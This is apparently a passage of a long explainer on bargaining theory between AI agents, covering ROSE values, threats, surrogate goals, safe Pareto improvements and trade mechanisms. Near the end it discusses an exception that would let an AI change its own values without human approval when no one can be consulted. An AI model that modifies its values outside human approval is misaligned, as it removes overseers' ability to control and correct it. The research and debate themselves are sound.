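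The formula also gives the average of what each player gets when moving first and when moving second. The second player can do better than the payment just described by offering the first player what that player would have extracted, in return for choosing the best joint plan, and keeping everything else. So if Bob moves first, he gets 100 and Alice gets 150, and if Alice moves first, he gets 50 and she gets 200. On average, Bob gets 75 and Alice gets 175.

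In these calculations, the second player knows the probability of each of the first player's actions, but not which action the first player takes. Otherwise, averaging the payoffs from the two orders of play could leave a player with less than its maximin payoff. Suppose Alice and Bob each call heads or tails, and she wins 1 dollar from him if they match and loses 1 dollar to him if they don't. She can also pass and collect 50 cents from him. If the second player saw the first one's call, Alice would get 50 cents moving first and 1 dollar moving second, so Bob would lose 75 cents on average. But he can limit his expected loss to 50 cents by tossing a coin to choose his call.

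ROSE is also linked to Yudkowsky's principle. Suppose Alice and Bob each insist on the division they would get by moving first. Bob refuses to let Alice have more than 150, and Alice refuses to let Bob have more than 50, so they get 200 in total and waste 50. If they then agree to split this 50 equally, Alice gets 175 and Bob gets 75.

### Extending the rule to many players

Diffractor found that the obvious way to extend ROSE to larger groups can leave a player with less than its maximin payoff. This method treats each coalition as one player and everyone outside it as another, uses ROSE to find what the coalition should get, and puts the results into the Shapley formula.

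Suppose Carol and Dan share a house that is worth 100 dollars to each of them. The house contains a bomb that will destroy it unless someone inserts a dollar. Diffractor treats the bomb as a third player, whose payoff is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so Carol and Dan must pay it at least a dollar between them to keep it from exploding.

If Carol is alone on her team, Dan and the bomb form the other team and bear the cost of preventing the explosion, so Carol's team is worth 100. If the bomb joins Carol, her team bears the cost and is worth 99. The bomb therefore adds −1 when it joins second and 0 when it joins first or last, so its Shapley value is −1/3. The housemates would pay it only 67 cents, so it would explode. Nine housemates would pay it only 20 cents.

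The repair is to put all the players in a random order of initiative without merging them into two teams. Number them by their place in that order, and let V(a, b) be what the team of players a to b can secure once everyone before player b has chosen. If b is the last player, V(a, b) is the largest total that b can produce for the team. Otherwise,

V(a, b) = max [V(a, b + 1) − V(b + 1, b + 1)],

where b chooses its strategy to make the difference as large as possible. The subtracted term is the payment that player b + 1 needs before it will help the team.

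The first player gets V(1, 1). Each later player b gets the amount by which it raises the team's value, V(1, b) − V(1, b − 1). The earlier players now choose their strategies to maximize each of these two values. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

In the house example, suppose the order is Carol, the bomb, Dan. The bomb can secure 0 by exploding, so Carol has to pay it a dollar. The bomb then gets 0, Carol keeps 99 and Dan keeps 100. The bomb gets 0 in every other order too. Carol and Dan each pay the dollar in half of all the orders, so their ROSE values are 99.50 each.

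### Properties, and the baker's complaint

Diffractor proved that the many-player value has the properties in Shapley's four axioms and gives each player at least its maximin payoff. Adding redundant actions or free, unconditional ways to destroy payoffs does not change the value. Small changes in preferences change it only slightly.

The uniqueness proof assumes that Alice can do nothing but pay. Diffractor later extended it to two active players, but found the axioms this required less convincing. Action monotonicity holds only for the player who moves first, so an extra action can still lower someone's average payoff. Nobody has found an efficient way to calculate the payoffs for a given order of initiative, or extended the rule to players with private information.

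Under ROSE, nobody can get more than their best payoff in the game without side payments. This property is also proved, but it looks more like a defect. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. He earns nothing either way, so Alice can have it for a cent. If Bob asks her before spending a dollar on ingredients, she will promise $1.01, which covers his costs but leaves him almost no profit. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she will want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does.

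This result depends on how we describe the game. Suppose the loaf is worth 5 dollars to Alice and either side can insist on a price. Whoever moves first can then extract the full 5 dollars, so ROSE gives them 2.50 dollars each. For the same reason, ROSE sets the price in the 12-dollar sale at 8 dollars, as Nash's rule does. Bob does badly only if the game doesn't let him withhold the loaf until Alice pays. Whether he has the right to do so is a judgement we can't derive from the ROSE formula.

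### Bargaining without payments

When the parties can't pay each other, Diffractor uses weighted utility as an imaginary currency, as Harsanyi did. A ROSE point is an outcome at which the ROSE value, calculated in that currency, requires no payment.

For a pure bargaining problem, this leads to a simple condition. Let m and n again be the most that A and B could get from a deal the other would accept. An efficient outcome with payoffs a and b and positive weights w_A and w_B is a ROSE point if

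w_A(m − a) = w_B(n − b).

The weights come from the slope of the line that touches the feasible set at that outcome. Measured in the imaginary currency, both parties give up the same amount compared with their best possible deals. Where smooth trade-offs are possible, Nash's rule can be written similarly, as w_A(a − a₀) = w_B(b − b₀). It equalises the parties' gains over no deal, whereas ROSE equalises their concessions. In the computing-time problem, ROSE gives A 5/9 (0.556) of the time, compared with 0.667 under Nash's rule.

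The disagreement point therefore matters only if it changes m or n. Suppose A and B must choose between a deal that gives them 10 and 5, a deal that gives them 8 and 9, and any lottery over the two. The table shows the results for different disagreement points:

| Payoffs without a deal (A, B) | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 8, 9 | 9, 7 |
| 0, −20 | 10, 5 | 9, 7 |
| 0, 6 | 8, 9 | 8.75, 7.5 |

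If A finds a way to make failure to agree much worse for B, B's payoff under Nash's rule falls from 9 to 5, but the ROSE point doesn't move. An outside option worth 6 to B does move it, because B can now refuse the first deal. A can no longer hope for 10, so B's share rises.

Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who picks the deal, provided the loser can still walk away. No feasible deal has a larger weighted total than the ROSE point, so moving there from A's favourite deal gains B at least as much as A loses, measured in the imaginary currency. A's loss is its concession, which equals B's. B therefore gets at least the average of its best payoff and its payoff under A's favourite deal, which is what the coin toss is worth to B. The same argument applies to A. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee this. In the table's first row, the coin toss is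 worth 9 to A, but Nash's rule gives A only 8.

With the coin toss, a party has no reason to misstate which deal it likes best, because it may be the one that has to pick. ROSE points don't offer this protection in general. *Ultimatum Game* notes that Armstrong had already proved that no efficient bargaining solution can remove every incentive to lie about one's utility function.

A problem can also have several ROSE points. Suppose three deals give A and B payoffs of 10 and 0, 8 and 8, and 0 and 10, and the parties can again use lotteries. The compromise of 8 each is a ROSE point, and so are the lotteries that give them 8.75 and 5, or 5 and 8.75, on average. B would do no better under the first of these lotteries than under the coin toss, yet A could defend it with the same rule that B uses to defend 8 each.

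Diffractor suggests treating the choice among ROSE points as a new bargaining problem. If the parties agree that each will get at least the value of its worst ROSE point, the next round starts from 5 each. Each party's worst ROSE point is then worth about 6.9 to it, and about 7.6 after another round, so the range in dispute shrinks quickly toward 8 each. Diffractor hasn't proved that this works in general, and a stubborn party could still refuse to take part.

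Outside pure bargaining problems, a game without payments may not always have a ROSE point. Diffractor proved that equilibria of this kind exist for any rule that meets six conditions, but ROSE fails one of them. That condition requires a player to keep some positive value for the help it can give others, even as its weight shrinks to zero. Under ROSE, the others compensate the player only for what it gives up by helping, and that amount also shrinks to zero. Diffractor expected that a modified proof could get around this.

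### Threats that depend on what the other side does

Bob's button doesn't help him because it reduces Alice's payoff whatever she does. A conditional threat, which harms her only if she makes a particular choice, can still benefit him under ROSE.

In the hotel example, suppose Alice gains the power to have Bob fined 15 dollars whenever he runs the machine at night. If she moves first, he now prefers to run it by day and earn 30, so she can extract 60 instead of 50. Alice's ROSE value rises from 50 to 55 and Bob's falls from 40 to 35, even though he never pays the fine.

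But a fine of 1,000 dollars would gain her no more than that. Once Bob prefers the day, Alice gets 60 when she moves first, which is her best possible payoff, so a harsher penalty can't raise it. The benefit of a conditional threat therefore depends on how much better its favourite outcome is for the threatener, not on how much harm the threat could do. If both sides acquire unlimited conditional threats, each gets its best payoff when it moves first. The hot-dog sellers already get theirs that way, so even conditional threats gain them nothing.

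It's debatable whether a rule should resist every conditional threat. Alice's fine may be a reasonable way to protect her guests' sleep. Someone who locks up their gold also makes stealing it less attractive, and few would want a rule that ignored the lock. A promise to pay Bob only if he works by day is conditional too. Diffractor later reported another candidate rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but still had much to work out.

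### Why an agent shouldn't commit to a threat

A more basic objection is that refusing unfair offers looks like a threat itself. In *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?*, a proposer plans to keep 9 of 10 dollars. The responder announces that it will refuse anything below 5 dollars, although refusing the remaining 1 dollar would hurt them both. The responder says this only to win a better offer. If agents should never give in to threats, the proposer should apparently ignore this announcement.

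Some replies appeal to a default that both sides should treat as legitimate, such as an equal split or the wider culture's idea of fairness. A demand for 5 dollars then protects the default, and a demand for 9 is an attempt to get more. This seems right, but the default has to come from outside the game's payoffs. Yudkowsky's rule at least doesn't depend on which demands we call threats. Under his rule, if a responder insists on 9 dollars, the proposer can offer 9 some of the time, but rarely enough that the responder would have done better by demanding 5.

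Critics also ask why only the target of a threat should be able to commit. Alice's refusal to pay for the button works if Bob adjusts to it. But Bob could commit to pressing the button whatever Alice does, and expect her to adjust to him. A reader of *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* similarly argued that an agent free to choose any policy should choose a harmful fallback if that gets it more.

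ROSE avoids this contest by assuming that whoever moves second pursues its own interests and can't first announce a policy of punishing the other side. Diffractor chose this assumption deliberately, because if Bob can choose a policy for responding to Alice, then Alice can choose a policy for responding to Bob's policies, and so on. From the first of these extra steps onward, each side has a reason to threaten as much harm as it can. Excluding these steps gives an attractive standard, but a self-interested agent might still take them.

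Samin replies that an agent should respond to a committed threatener as it would to any other, by giving in just rarely enough that the threatener can expect to end up slightly worse off for making the threat. Agents that foresee this won't make the commitment. The same applies if someone builds a simple machine to deliver the threat. A boulder that happens to roll onto the road is different, because swerving doesn't encourage anyone to send more boulders. But the target has to tell these cases apart, and threateners have a reason to make that difficult.

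DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that such policies solve the problem only if the other side adopts a similar policy or adjusts to them. To avoid exploitation, two agents may each decide what to demand without looking at the other's policy, and their demands may then clash. DiGiovanni thinks fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents accept them, and expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But an agent with unusual values or beliefs could find the risk worth taking.

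DiGiovanni also sees a problem with Yudkowsky's proposal that agents who disagree about fairness should settle for an inefficient compromise. Suppose an aggressive agent expects its counterpart to back down rather than face a costly fight. If the two agree in advance to a procedure that prevents such fights, the counterpart has less to fear and may demand more, so the aggressive agent might refuse to take part. The counterpart could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, and that is harder to verify than most promises. Surrogate goals, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, are instead meant to make threats less harmful if someone carries them out.

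## Limiting the damage without agreeing on a split: safe Pareto improvements

Suppose two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind a successor agent to demand 60 percent of it. Each needs a little time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before either finds out. The demands would then add up to 120 percent, and neither side could back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk introduces its 2026 agenda with this case. Since the two AIs may never settle on a shared rule such as Nash's or the ROSE value, the agenda has the more modest aim of making failed bargaining less damaging.

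The AIs could try to avoid the clash by promising to drop demands that turn out to be incompatible. But an AI that makes this promise gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

### Commitments first, demands later

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how two agents, Alice and Bob, can get into this position. Each chooses a program that decides what to demand and can take the other's program into account. The model divides their interaction at a time T, when both first know which program the other has committed to.

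Before T, an agent can commit to all or part of its program, for instance by ruling out any share below half. It can also spend the time thinking or developing better ways to commit. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Closing them makes sense for Alice if Bob would commit to a high demand only because he expects her to see it and give in. But Bob may be closing his channels too, and then neither agent can see in advance that their demands conflict.

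After T, the programs exchange demands and state what each side will do if the talks fail. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might insist on half and fight if Bob's program disagrees. The agents either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands and do what they said they would do if the talks failed.

The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. It leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. It doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does, because that would require them to predict each other correctly. In the model, two AIs can both reasonably demand 60 percent if each expects the other to yield.

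A reader commenting on the model pointed out that a clash need not destroy everything. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for each point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so they waste only 6 percent of the resource. But the losses grow quickly with the demands. If both sides demand 60 percent under the same formula, they end up with 20 percent each.

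### Why cheaper conflict is not enough

It may seem that the parties should simply agree to fight less destructively. The game of Chicken shows why this can backfire. Suppose the two drivers' payoffs are as follows:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each dares one time in six. They crash in about 3 percent of games, and each gets 2.67 on average. Now suppose better bumpers raise the payoff from a crash to −2. Each driver then dares two times in five, they crash in 16 percent of games, and the average payoff falls to 2.20. The drivers are worse off, even though each crash is less harmful, because they take more risks.

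An agreement on one outcome has a different problem, which is that a driver may refuse it. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each. But a driver who expects to dare while the other swerves expects to get 5, and will refuse the coin toss. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim they do.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around both problems. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained before. It replaces each original outcome with one that is at least as good for everyone, so the parties don't need to agree on which outcome was likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the usual method as reducing the costs of conflict while committing to bargain as if those costs were unchanged. Better bumpers reduce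 the costs but don't include the commitment.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a new goal added to an agent as a harmless target for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the new goal to a honeypot.

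Suppose Bob can threaten to wreck Alice's data centre, which would cost her 100 and him 20. A surrogate goal would work like this:

1. Alice hands her negotiations to a successor agent that also cares about something worthless to her, such as a string of digits on a public server. The successor minds losing the digits slightly more than losing the data centre.
2. Alice proves this to Bob.
3. Bob threatens to delete the digits, because that threat is just as persuasive and costs him a little less to carry out.
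4. If the talks fail, Bob deletes the digits and the data centre survives.

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Alice can get the same effect without changing what her successor values, through a commitment to give in to threats against the digits exactly as often as she would to threats against the data centre.

Bob's threat remains profitable, and may even become slightly more so, whereas the ROSE value is designed to remove that profit. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with Nash's rule. If carrying out a threat would cost Alice T and Bob C, and α measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1, then under this rule she pays Bob α(T − C)/2. With a fully credible threat against the data centre, she pays 40. If deleting the digits costs Bob 18 instead of 20, she pays 41, and if it costs him nothing, she pays 50.

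Alice therefore wants the threat against the digits to be only slightly cheaper for Bob than the threat against the data centre, so she needs to know his costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies such private information as a main obstacle. If wrecking the data centre would cost Bob only 10, he won't switch to a decoy that costs him 18. To be safe, Alice could make the digits very cheap to delete, but then she pays more whenever she gives in.

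### Programs that renegotiate

A second method keeps the agents' goals unchanged and gives them another chance after a clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study agents that simultaneously submit computer programs, where each program can read the other's code before it acts.

In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may expect the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but yield to a program that always insists on a different one. Each assistant's best reply is then a program that always insists on its own favourite.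 If both use such programs, there is no meeting, even though the programs could read each other's code.

A renegotiation program adds a few steps to whatever program the agent would have used, its default:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

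If both assistants propose slot 3 as the replacement for a missed meeting, both principals get 1 instead of 0. Adding these steps can't hurt an agent as long as the other side doesn't treat it worse for having them, because the result is the same as before if the proposals don't match, and both sides gain if they do. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent that believes it won't be treated worse always has a renegotiation program that is at least as good for it as its default.

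But the proposals have to match, which brings back the original problem. The first assistant may propose slot 1 while the second proposes slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program submit a list of acceptable improvements. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

The lists can also depend on the other side's program. If they couldn't, the first assistant might hesitate to add slot 3 to its list. Adding it would let the meeting happen even if the counterpart is stubborn, but if the counterpart is more flexible, the rule might pick slot 3 when it would otherwise have picked a slot better for the first principal.

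### What each agent can be sure of

The main theorem concerns the lowest payoff an agent gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, each principal's lowest payoff is 1, which they get when the meeting takes place in the other's favourite slot.

Suppose the talks would otherwise end with no meeting. The first assistant adds to its list every outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. These outcomes are slot 3, slot 1 and the lotteries between them. The second assistant does the same with the roles swapped, adding slot 3, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. The lists now overlap at slot 3, so both principals get at least 1.

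These additions are safe because they offer the other side no more than its worst efficient payoff. Bigger concessions might not be safe, because if the first assistant also listed a lottery worth 2 to each principal, a counterpart that would have settled for slot 1 could hold out for the lottery.

The theorem requires each agent to be certain that the other side won't respond worse to a program because it renegotiates with lists, and that if the agent adds outcomes of the kind just described, the other side will respond only by accepting some of them as well. Each agent then expects to do at least as well by adding these outcomes as by leaving them out. If agents also add them when indifferent, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. This holds even if they are wrong about what the other will demand and don't share an idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's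 2013 proposal, described in the previous section, gives agents the same protection if they all use it, but Yudkowsky didn't prove that each would choose to.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé and colleagues) applies the theorem to two nations that dispute a territory worth 100. A war would leave each with −50. The worst efficient outcome for a nation is to give up the whole territory without a fight, which is worth 0. Renegotiation thus ensures that neither gets less than 0, however aggressively both bargain, but it doesn't ensure more. Each nation may propose only its own favourite outcome if it expects the other to accept that as a fallback, and the territory's value can still go to waste.

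The required beliefs are plausible, since punishing an agent for these additions wouldn't benefit the punisher. But the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two reasons they might not hold. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might bargain more aggressively against those that do. And the additions give a counterpart a fallback, so it loses less by being stubborn in the renegotiation itself. Making the offer conditional might solve the second problem, but nobody has confirmed this formally. The theorem also requires simultaneous commitments, readable code and known payoffs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave sequential moves and private information to later work.

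### Token games

Both methods so far require seeing inside the other agent, but a government or company may be unable to prove what its negotiator wants. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for commitments that others can verify afterwards just by watching what the parties do.

Their main tool is the token game. The players first commit to act in the real game according to the result of a substitute game. They then write down their moves in the substitute game and reveal them simultaneously. These moves have no other effect. Two assumptions make this useful. The first is that players never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, so removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that players play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the units and starting points of the payoffs.

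Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, whatever the first player does. The second player always does better by swerving, so by default nobody concedes and the game is the one in the earlier table. The token game replaces every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5:

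| Moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

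Each token payoff is at least as high as the original, and most are higher. If each player expected to get 5, they couldn't have agreed on a single outcome, because no outcome is worth more than 8 in total. They can still agree on the token game because each can keep its own expectation about who will back down.

The token game also avoids the problem with the bumpers. It raises the crash payoff to −2 but changes the other payoffs too, so daring is as risky as before relative to swerving. In the random equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

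Payments aren't always necessary. In the 2025 paper, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it with its navy or by announcement. If only one sends its navy, the original payoffs are 5 and 0. A token game that uses only lotteries over the countries' real options changes these payoffs to 5 and 2.

### When an improvement exists

A token game must apply a linear function to each player's payoffs, such as 0.5v + 2.5. It can't change the payoffs of an efficient outcome, because any gain for one player would be a loss for another. If a two-player game might end in either of two efficient outcomes with different payoffs, the payoffs of both must stay the same, and the only linear function that keeps them the same leaves every other payoff unchanged too. Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has three such outcomes, so no plain token game can improve it.

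Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three further abilities that make improvements more common:

- **Burning utility.** Sometimes the players can raise one side's payoff only by raising the other's too, which would change the structure of the game. In one example, the first player should get 5 instead of 4 while the second stays at 0. The players choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and the second destroys its 5. In two-player games that have no plain token improvement, burning can benefit only one of the players.
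- **Paying each other.** If one driver in ordinary Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while the other swerves, payments allow an improvement that raises this driver's other payoffs. The other driver gains nothing.
- **Betting with an outsider.** In ordinary Chicken, the players can sell a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare in the token game. If that happens, they actually both swerve, collect 6 between them and pay the buyer 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. Nothing is destroyed, and they keep the price of the contract. A buyer who expects the random equilibrium would pay up to 2/3, which raises the players' average total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

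The contract works in almost every game in which the players might waste something. But its buyer profits when both players dare, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the buyer can't influence the players. The players also mustn't make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. And they mustn't infer anything about each other from the price, which an escrow service could keep secret until they have moved.

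How hard it is to find an improvement depends on what the parties can commit to. For token games with lotteries, a computer can find one in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. This remains true with burning and payments. Disarmament, in which players give up some of their options, is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a safe disarmament exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If all players can reveal what they would have done by default, finding an improvement is easy again, and one exists whenever the default might be wasteful.

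*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements for someone who chooses which game others will play, such as the designer of a negotiation platform. If the assumptions about how the outcomes of different games relate can be arbitrary, verifying that one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, which is similarly hard. Under natural assumptions like the two behind token games, a few simple inference rules are enough to derive every valid conclusion efficiently.

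To see how widely the methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 options per player. The table shows the percentage of games in which each method offered an improvement:

| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same one | Players prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
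| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| New goals for the players' agents | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| New goals with payments | 12.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

Token games with payments are by far the most widely applicable, but in 71 percent of the games they improve, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to oppose the agreement or to put effort into reaching it. Games with random payoffs are also a poor guide to real disputes, which often resemble ordinary Chicken. In Chicken, even payments don't help unless one side values winning more than the other does.

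### Choosing among improvements

When several improvements exist, the parties may disagree about which to use. Two countries on the brink of war might both prefer a lottery for the territory to fighting, but one wants odds that match its chance of winning the war and the other wants even odds. In the random games, such disagreements were rare when players gave their agents new goals. They were more common when players could pay each other, because payments can shift the gains between them.

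The theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues is a partial answer, because it shows that agents can avoid outcomes worse than full surrender without agreeing on the best improvement. This matters most when conflict is very destructive. If war would leave each nation with −1,000 instead of −50, renegotiation would still keep both at 0 or above, and they would be left disputing at most the 100 that the territory is worth.

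### Better than what?

Oesterheld has described a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements. The original proof compares an improvement with one default, in which each party tells its agent to play the real game as it sees fit, but a party has other choices. In the concession game, the first player does at least as well with the token game as with the original. It could instead commit to daring whatever happens, and would get 5 if the second player saw this and swerved. The proof doesn't show that the token game is better for the first player than this commitment.

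One reply, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to look for changes that improve on every program an agent might choose. An agent that wants to commit to daring can use that commitment as its default and add renegotiation. Another reply is to have the agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then consider other commitments, which makes the order of events important.

### Higher demands once conflict is cheaper

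A safe improvement leaves the parties' demands unchanged, but parties that expect this protection may choose higher demands to begin with. DiGiovanni has the same worry about Yudkowsky's compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that a counterpart might set before taking part.

The first condition requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. An AI that demands 60 percent in either case meets this condition, even though it might have demanded 50 percent if it had never expected to renegotiate. The second condition rules this out by requiring that the agent's expectations about the other side's participation don't affect its demand. This is a stronger protection but much harder to verify. The organisation hasn't settled whether counterparts would insist on it.

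Surrogate goals may satisfy the second condition if they are adopted before the demands are set. A successor that truly minds losing the digits has a reason to keep its demands moderate. But if Alice sets the demands before creating the successor, she knows that any threat will target digits she doesn't care about, so she can risk demanding 90 percent.

### Shutting the option out too early

An agent that commits to its demands too early may therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal. Developers could also rule the option out by accident. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, a company forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs has killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. The organisation suggests making an exception for surrogate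 goals when the AI can't consult people.

The organisation expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since all sides gain from them, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements, and to compile a checklist of risk factors for developers. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. They also warn that training AIs to avoid early commitments could backfire by delaying commitments that support safe Pareto improvements.

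### Who gets how much

Even if all of this works, the parties still have to divide the gains. In the concession game, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 with or without the token game, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. The token game doesn't affect which of them should swerve. A surrogate goal likewise protects Alice's data centre but not the money she pays Bob.

The protection is also weak where failure means only a missed opportunity. In the 12-dollar sale, the seller's lowest gain in any efficient outcome is 0, at a price of 2 dollars, and the buyer's is also 0, at a price of 14 dollars. Both get 0 if there is no sale. So if the seller's agent insists on 13 dollars and the buyer's agent on 3, the theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantees them no more than they would get without a sale.

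## Leaving the split to the rules of the marketplace

The seller's agent that insists on 13 dollars and the buyer's agent that insists on 3 may both be hiding the worst price they would accept. Mechanism designers, the economists and computer scientists who study such situations, assume that agents will hide this. They look for a procedure, such as an auction, that produces good results even when every agent uses it selfishly, rather than asking the agents to agree on a fair split.

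Most rules for splitting a surplus give agents a reason to lie. Suppose a marketplace asks both sides of the 12-dollar sale for their limits and applies Nash's rule, which sets the price halfway between them. If the seller's agent reports 10 dollars instead of 2, the price rises from 8 to 12. The buyer's agent has a similar reason to report 4 instead of 14. If both exaggerate, the seller's reported minimum is higher than the buyer's reported maximum, and the marketplace cancels the sale.

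### What no procedure can guarantee

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a cleverer procedure could avoid this. Let s be the least the seller would accept and b the most the buyer would pay. A good procedure should have four properties:

- Truthfulness: each agent does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Voluntary participation: no agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
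- No subsidy: the procedure doesn't need money from outside.
- Efficiency: the item changes hands whenever b is higher than s.

They proved that no procedure has all four if the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range can occur. This covers free-form haggling as well as formal auctions, because a mediator could ask the agents for their values and play whatever strategies they would have used in the negotiation. An agent that gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by choosing a different strategy in the original negotiation.

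Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the procedure is efficient, so they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with value b then trades with probability b. If its value were a cent higher, it could still report b and gain an extra cent every time it traded, so it must gain at least that much more by reporting honestly. Adding up these increments from 0 to b gives the buyer an expected gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need an average of 1/6 for the same reason. But the trades produce only 1/6 on average, so someone else would have to contribute another 1/6.

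The theorem doesn't apply when there are suitable gaps between the possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. A fixed price of 5 dollars would also have saved the sale in which the seller's agent asked for 14 dollars without knowing whether the buyer's limit was 14 or 6, because the buyer would have accepted it in either case.

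Fixed prices become less useful when there are more kinds of goods to trade. In *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) considered a price set from outside and counted only the gains from trades that both sides want at that price. A truthful procedure can achieve all of these gains when there is a single item, but with M kinds of goods, no truthful procedure can guarantee more than 1/M of them.

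### The sealed-offer game

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure that leaves room for exaggeration. The seller and the buyer each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose again that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller's agent asks for slightly more, it raises the price by half the increase in every sale that still goes through, but loses the sales in which the buyer's bid was only just high enough. In the game's linear equilibrium, the seller's agent balances these effects by asking for 2s/3 + 1/4, and the buyer's agent bids 2b/3 + 1/12. Each strategy is the best reply to the other.

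If s is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the ask is 0.45 and the bid is about 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47. If b is only 0.5, the bid falls to about 0.42 and there is no trade, although a trade would have produced a surplus of 0.2. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

The agents therefore miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. The average gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better for these values.

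Other simple procedures realise less, and some of them also favour one side. The table gives average gains as percentages of the possible 1/6:

| Procedure | Total | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Price fixed at 0.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Seller makes one final offer | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | 75 | 25 | 50 |

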